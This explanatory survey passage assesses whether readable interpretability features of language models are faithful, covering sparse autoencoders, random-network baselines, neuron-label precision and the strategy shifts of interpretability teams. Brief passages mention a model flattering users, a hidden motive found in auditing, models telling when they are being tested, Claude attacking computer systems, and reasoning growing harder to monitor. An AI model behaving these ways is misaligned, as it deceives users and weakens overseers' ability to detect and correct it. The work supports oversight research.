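Using several judges wouldn't fully solve these problems. In Paulo and Belrose's comparison, the four larger language models correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.91 and with people at 0.77 to 0.84, so they probably share some tendencies that people don't. A judge's size also matters, since Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, found the outsider only 27% of the time and agreed least with people.

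### Passing for the wrong reason

People and model judges can agree about a feature and both be wrong. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from a model that predicts protein shapes. A language model took the intruder test on the SAE's features and was right in 34.3% of 5,640 trials. A simple rule that compared only which amino acids the examples highlighted, without using protein structure, was right in 36.3%. Of the 17 features that passed with the language model as judge, 16 also passed with the rule.

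A feature that responds to one kind of amino acid is readable, but a biologist might have hoped for something less obvious, such as a type of fold. Single-word features in language models can also be readable but too obvious to be useful. In a test where people look for the example that doesn't belong, if all the genuine examples highlight "the" and the outsider doesn't, anyone can find the outsider without knowing that the feature responds to "the" only in physics texts.

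Labels that are too broad can score well for a similar reason. Suppose a feature responds only to tennis, but its label is "sport". A judge who uses the label to sort ten passages about tennis and ten about cooking will get all 20 right. If the other ten are about football instead, the judge will expect all 20 to activate the feature and be right about only ten, so the label's score will fall from 100% to 50%.

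The remedy is to choose wrong answers that resemble the right ones. In the human evaluation for *SAEExplainer*, people read a description and chose between a text that strongly activated the feature and a text with a similar meaning that did not activate it. The trained explainer's descriptions helped people more than those of other methods. In this kind of test, "sport" scores poorly as a label for a tennis feature. But the test still relies on strong activations, so it doesn't measure what a feature does when it is barely active.

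Plausibility ratings are the easiest test to pass for the wrong reason. In *From Input to Output*, the two researchers agreed on 92.5% of their pass-or-fail decisions without having to use an interpretation to predict anything. Their agreement shows that they had similar standards for what sounds right.

### Readable features on practical tasks

If readable features give people real insight into a model, they should help with practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published results on one such task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear classifier trained directly on the model's activations did better than classifiers that used SAE features, including on kinds of prompt that differed from the training examples. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

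*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and for steering a language model towards them, similarly found that SAEs weren't competitive on either task. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

These results show that a feature with a good readability score may not be the best tool for detecting the concept it is named after. The features may still have been readable. A feature can have a sensible label and miss many of the relevant cases, as when absorption leaves a feature for Arabic script inactive on the prefix "al-". A classifier trained on labelled examples isn't limited to one dictionary entry, so it learns whatever direction best separates the examples.

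*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) replies that critics have tested SAEs on the wrong tasks. Detection and steering start with a concept someone has already named. The paper argues that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts researchers don't yet know about, such as an unsuspected bias in a model's decisions or a new predictor of a patient's health.

Readability matters more in a search for unknown biases than in detecting known ones, because nobody can train a classifier for a bias they haven't thought of, and someone has to recognise the bias when it is found. But SAEs should also be compared with simple methods of finding unknown biases. For example, an auditor could give a language model a few hundred of the audited model's answers and ask what looks odd. If that turned up the same biases, the SAE would have added little. The auditing experiments with natural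 language autoencoders made a comparison of this kind. Auditors who had the autoencoders found a hidden motive several times as often as those without them, though still in a minority of attempts.

A concept can also fall between known and unknown, when an auditor knows what the problem is but has no examples that isolate it. For example, if nearly all the nurses in a collection of biographies are women and nearly all the surgeons are men, a classifier trained on them can't easily learn profession without gender. Someone who can read the features could switch off those for gender without new labels. The fair comparison would be with deleting words such as "she" and "his" from the text, which requires no SAE.

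### Two laboratories change direction

After the negative results, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced a larger change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), from trying to reverse-engineer networks to solving specific problems in making advanced AI safe. The team would measure progress on proxy tasks, tests chosen to stand in for those problems. Its summary recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and designing something more complex only when these fail.

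In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet could tell that it was being tested. Simple steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations, had worked better there than complex methods.

Even some supporters of the field accepted that it had produced few safety results. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gave the example of GPT-4o, which for a time flattered its users excessively. People noticed the fault in the model's behaviour, traced it by informal analysis and fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to examine the model's activations. Potts still favoured a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because behavioural tests will eventually miss something.

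*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if the pragmatic approach requires every method to beat simple baselines, the surviving methods will be those that improve the chosen metric, whether or not anyone understands the model better. A reader of the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Both objections carry some weight against judging young research only by its immediate uses, but less when someone already claims that a set of concepts explains a model, because an explanation ought to help a person predict something.

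A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described how Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its own priorities. The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey first argues that the need for interpretability is growing. Developers have to investigate why models misbehave, including in recent cases where Claude attacked real computer systems, and they often need to know what the model was "thinking". Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

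Both teams still examine activations, but they have become less willing to wait for a complete and readable inventory before using what they find. Neither decision should be treated as a measurement of readability. Lindsey's argument about unwritten reasoning makes readable activations more valuable, because the simpler method of reading the model's own words may stop working.

### One model, one task, five kinds of concept

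None of these studies compares all five approaches on the same model. An experiment that did so could also measure whether readability scores predict anything useful:

1. Choose one language model that sorts text into classes, and a task on which people can't easily guess its answers. Half of the test items should be ones that it gets wrong.
2. Have supporters of each approach explain the model's answers to the same set of texts, within the same reading time.
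3. Score each set of concepts with the intruder test and the simulation score, using similar texts as the wrong answers.
4. Let people study the explanations, then predict the model's answers to new texts without them. Include one group with no explanations and another with plausible explanations that have nothing to do with the model.
5. Check whether the approaches with the best readability scores also produce the largest gains in prediction.

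The reading limit is necessary because the approaches produce different amounts of material, from a handful of concepts to hundreds of neurons or pages of description. Each team would have to decide what to leave out, as it would for a real user. ECO-Concept, which trains concepts against a reader, replaces the classifier, so it would have to be adapted to learn its concepts from the chosen model's activations without changing the model.

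Such a study would need more people than most of those described so far, but it wouldn't be very expensive. Researchers need roughly 1,250 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 75% correct, and somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be alike. Colin and colleagues had about 30 people per group, each giving 21 answers, or about 630 answers per group. Doubling the group size and testing five approaches and two control groups would take about 420 people per task, which would cost about $600 at the $1.40 they paid each participant. The study would need several tasks, because the same method's usefulness varied so much between the husky and fox tasks.

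Language models could replace some participants. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes judging explanations by how much they improve a decision. In one of its cases, a language model acts as a security analyst deciding whether another model is toxic, with or without descriptions of that model's most important SAE features. Language models could try many more tasks than people could. But Poché and colleagues found that they often guess a classifier's answers without any explanation, so researchers would have to check that explanations that help a language model also help people.

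If the readability scores ranked the five approaches in the same order as the gains in prediction, researchers could keep using the scores as a less expensive substitute for experiments with people. If a less readable set of concepts led to better predictions, the more readable set probably left out something the model uses.

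## Whether a readable concept is true of the model

A concept can be easy to read for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned. Text already contains patterns that people recognise, such as repeated words, and an extraction method may return those patterns whatever the network does with them. People also tend to see a theme in almost any set of examples. Researchers therefore disagree about whether a high readability score is evidence that a method has found the concepts the network uses. Some suspect that the same method would score about as well on a network that had learned nothing.

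### Readable features in a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. In one version they also randomised the embeddings, which represent tokens at the model's input, while in another they kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random numbers for every token, so even two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common.

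They trained SAEs on each version, and a language model described 100 features from each SAE. A judge then saw passages with some tokens highlighted and decided whether the highlights marked where the feature was active. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The random networks' average scores were much closer to the trained model's than to the control's.

The researchers also published scores for a few randomly sampled features of the largest model. These are the results for ten features per network, two from each of five layers in the first half or so of the model:

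| Network | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.80–0.99 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.62–0.97 |
| Control with fresh noise for every token | 0.51 | 0.46–0.57 |

Ten features are too few to show whether the gap between 0.92 and 0.83 is real, but the random network clearly scores far above the control.

Some of its features scored well despite poor descriptions. One feature was active on the word "hand", and its description mentioned body parts and objects held in the hand. The description scored 0.92, but three of the feature's five examples contained "on the other hand". Another description scored 0.93 and was about the token "ol", although the examples contained words such as "undaunted", "vaunted" and "haunted". The judge may have noticed which highlights resembled each other without relying on the description.

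### Why random weights are enough

A random network still treats the same word in much the same way each time. Suppose the embedding of "record" is (3, 0), the embedding of "small" is (0, 3), and a layer multiplies them by random weights:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\6\end{pmatrix},\qquad W\begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-6\\3\end{pmatrix}.$$

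Every "record" ends up at (3, 6) and every "small" at (−6, 3), so an SAE can give each word its own feature. More generally, if the input is a sum of a few directions, $x=Dz$, the output is $Wx=(WD)z$. $W$ changes the directions but not $z$, the short list of what is present. In the control, "record" has a different embedding each time, so this pattern doesn't hold.

Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps can make their inputs look sparser than they are. The researchers leave open whether random networks mainly preserve the structure of text or add structure of their own.

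Features of this kind are mostly about single words. To measure this, the researchers calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. If one token gets everything, $H$ is 0. In the trained models this number rose in later layers, while in the random networks it stayed low. One feature in the trained model responded to parts of many surnames and still scored 0.90. In the random networks, features that covered many tokens generally had worse descriptions. The trained models therefore did have readable features that random weights couldn't produce, but the average score concealed them.

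### What the random-network control can show

An early version of the paper suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The later version claims only that a high average readability score doesn't prove a method has found complex, learned features. The evidence better supports this narrower claim, because all the models came from one family and the features did differ when the researchers measured something other than readability.

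Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (*SAEBench*, 2025) also argue against relying on a single score. They note that automatic readability scores often distinguish poorly between SAE designs, and they evaluate SAEs on eight measures instead. One measure, sparse probing, picks the feature that best matches a labelled concept, such as positive sentiment, and checks how well that feature alone predicts the label.

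The "record" feature is also true of the random network in one sense, because the network's activations change when the word appears. The control shows that training isn't needed to produce such a feature, but it can't show that the same feature in a trained model is false or unused.

### Random dictionaries

Another control leaves the model unchanged and randomises part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this with SAEs for the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. One variant fixed the feature directions at random values. A second let the directions change during training but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. A third fixed the encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature is active, at random values.

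The second variant came closest to an ordinary SAE. On Gemma, a language model used the descriptions to sort passages with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for the ordinary SAE. Its features were also about as good for editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says people speak there (0.73 against 0.72).

This baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point $r$ can be written as

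$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Training can choose $u$ freely, so the feature can have an overlap of 0.6 with something it has learned. Two random directions in this layer, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically overlap by only about $1/\sqrt{2304}\approx0.02$. The encoder was also fully trained.

The stricter variants did worse. With completely fixed directions, the editing score fell to about 0.55. With fixed encoder weights, only about 30% of features had descriptions that were more than 70% accurate. Korznikov and colleagues say in summary that their baselines match trained SAEs, but trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of their 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

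Even so, the gap on sparse probing was often small. On Gemma, the best baseline scored 0.69 and the ordinary SAE 0.72. A dictionary with 73,728 entries will contain some that match a given concept by luck, if the model's activations carry information about it. So a good score on sparse probing is weak evidence that the dictionary as a whole is right.

The same researchers also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some very rare. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Real networks may be different, but this shows that an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well with mostly the wrong concepts.

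### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had deliberately tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If an analyst tests 1,000 places and accepts any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, about 50 will pass even if none of them responds.

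*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the comparison with neural networks, using a language model with random weights that processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether the sentence was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the weak correlations, but not necessarily the classifier's success, because random weights also pass on information about the words.

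The paper therefore proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers first decide which questions about the network the explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they will allow, and how they will measure errors. The expected error of an explanation $e$ is

$$L(e)=\mathbb E_q\big[D(\text{network's answer to }q,\ e\text{'s answer to }q)\big],$$

where $q$ is a question, such as how the zebra score changes when the stripes disappear, and $D$ measures the difference between the two answers.

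Low reconstruction error isn't enough to establish an explanation if incompatible explanations achieve it too. For example, the concepts "stripes" and "grass" reconstruct an activation exactly as well as "stripes plus grass" and "grass minus stripes". Researchers can narrow the choice by allowing only certain explanations, such as sparse ones, or by also asking what happens when they change the network. If several explanations still fit, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

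It also recommends testing every finding against an explicit alternative. An analyst applies the same method to $B$ randomised networks and computes

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B+1}.$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. The size of the difference also matters. In the sample from Heap and colleagues, the trained model's features scored 0.41 above the noise control but only 0.09 above the random network, and the 0.09 difference is the better estimate of what training added.

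Instead of randomising all the weights, an analyst can randomise one block of the model, use a partly trained version, or shuffle the labels. Some of these checks take no more computation than running the model once. Many of the improvements to methods so far, such as random baselines, are statistical, which weakens the objection that better methods will solve these problems without new statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, where researchers are still looking for ideas to test, and studies of what people understand. A user study of readability thus doesn't need a comparison with a random network, unless someone cites the study as evidence about the model.

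### The same neuron on different datasets

Concepts found in a trained network can also be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the language model BERT. A neuron often seemed to represent one simple concept in one collection of text and a different one in another. They attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow range of sentences in each commonly used collection.

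Suppose a neuron's activation is the amount of music in a sentence plus the amount of seafaring. Its strongest examples would all be about music in a collection of concert reviews, and all about the sea in a collection of ships' logs. An analyst working with either collection could find a clear concept, test it on more text from the same collection, and get an excellent score without learning that the label fails elsewhere.

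### Hits, misses and false alarms

A label such as "days of the week" implies that the unit is active on days of the week and on nothing else. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested both parts of this claim in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They sampled 300 GPT-2 neurons whose GPT-4 descriptions had a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each neuron, they collected sentences containing things the description covers, and other sentences on which the neuron was active.

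On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the inputs its description covered (precision), and the description covered 50% of the inputs that activated the neuron (recall). The neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and it was also active on a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

An explanation can have errors like these and still get a high simulation score because of how researchers choose the test examples. In an invented example, 100 out of 10,000 sentences mention a day of the week, and the neuron behaves as follows.

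| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence mentions a day | 60 hits | 40 false alarms |
| Sentence doesn't mention a day | 60 misses | 9,840 correct rejections |

The label's precision is 60/100 = 0.60 and its recall is 60/120 = 0.50. But if the neuron's strongest responses are all to days, five top examples will all fit the label. The label will probably be right about five random sentences too. Only 100 of the 10,000 sentences are false alarms or misses, so the chance that none of the five is an error is $0.99^5$, or about 95%. The label will therefore usually score ten out of ten, although it is wrong on 40% of the sentences that mention a day and fails to cover half of the sentences that activate the neuron. Measuring accuracy over all 10,000 sentences doesn't reveal the problem either, since the label is right on 99% of them.

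Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so their test is strict. An analyst who cares only about strong activations might find fewer errors. The descriptions also did far better than descriptions taken from random neurons, which scored zero. But these were the best 0.6% of the descriptions, and within that group a higher simulation score wasn't associated with a better result on this test.

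Vague wording makes such errors harder to find. More than 30% of the descriptions in the full collection contained the phrase "related to". If a neuron is described as representing "pizza and related food items", it isn't clear whether pasta should activate it, so almost any result can seem to fit the description.

### Coffee and coffins

SAE features can have the same problem. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) gives an example in its title of a feature that is active on an unrelated word. "Coffee" and "coffin" share their first four letters, so such a feature may respond partly to spelling. A person who looked only at the examples that activate the feature most strongly would have no reason to suspect this.

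Researchers tried to reproduce Anthropic's results for Claude 3 Sonnet using public SAEs for Llama 3.1. They could extract features and use them to steer the model, but the steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. Features with similar themes were also hard to tell apart. The findings may not apply fully to Claude, since the researchers had to assume that different models learn similar features.

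Under one definition, part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept appears in the input and if changing it changes the role the concept plays in the output. Labels based on top examples provide evidence only for the first condition.

### Changing the unit

Huang and colleagues also tested the second half. GPT-2 can complete "The year after 2000 is" with "2001". If certain neurons represent the year, copying their activations from this sentence into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from "2024" to "2001". The researchers ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, times and places, and counted how often the answer changed as expected.

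On most tasks, neurons that GPT-4 had labelled with the relevant concept did about as well as randomly chosen neurons. Number neurons did better than random, but much worse than neurons the researchers chose by how closely their activations followed the concept. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the closest match accounted for about 80% of the effect. So some neurons were involved in the task, but the labels were a poor way to find them.

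Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing one neuron was enough. This doesn't prove that the individual neurons were irrelevant, because networks often have several routes to the same answer, and when an analyst changes one neuron, others may compensate. A negative result is more informative if the analyst also changes groups of neurons, as they did. They tested descriptions that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 for an older model, and newer ones may do better.

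### Describing what a unit does

One remedy is to base the description on a feature's effects as well as on what activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) introduced two ways to do this that require little compute. One strengthens the feature and records which tokens become more likely. The other compares the feature's direction with the output direction of each token in the model's vocabulary and lists the closest matches. A language model then writes a description from these tokens.

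These descriptions captured a feature's effect on the output better than descriptions based on its inputs. Combining both kinds of information gave the best results in tests of predicting what activates a feature and what it does. The method also helped find inputs that activate features researchers had thought were never active.

The "John" neuron in Llama shows why it is useful to describe both a neuron's inputs and its output. Its inputs look unrelated until you know its output, and you can't predict when that output will occur from the output alone. A list of likely tokens is also harder to interpret for units in early layers, which affect the next word mostly through later computations.

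### Whether readability costs faithfulness

The invented neuron for days of the week suggests that readability and faithfulness can rise together, up to a point. Suppose all 60 hits mention Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and all 40 false alarms mention other days. Changing the label to "Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday" raises its precision from 0.60 to 1.00 without making it harder to read. Combining evidence from inputs and outputs can improve a label in the same way.

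The 60 misses are harder to fix. If they have nothing in common, the label can cover them only by becoming a long list, which is harder to use. Leaving them out keeps the label short but omits half of what the neuron does. The conflict between readability and accuracy is stronger when researchers raise readability scores without making the explanation more accurate, either by deleting concepts that people can't recognise or by rewarding a language model for descriptions too vague to disprove.

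Researchers can show which of these has happened by reporting a few controls alongside the readability score:

1. **Random networks.** Apply the whole method to the same network with random weights, and report the difference in scores. For an SAE, do the same with random directions or encoder weights.
2. **Errors in both directions.** Report precision and recall on inputs chosen to challenge the label, including weak activations, similar but unrelated inputs, and a second dataset. For images, edited pairs can isolate the concept.
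3. **Effects on the output.** Change the unit and compare the result with equally large changes to random units.
4. **Stability and selection.** Repeat the extraction with other random seeds, and report how many concepts the researchers examined, tested and discarded.

Passing the first control shows that a score depends on training, and passing the second shows that the label matches the unit's activity. Only the third tests whether the unit affects the model's answers in the way the label suggests, so it matters most in a study that explains why a model gave an answer.
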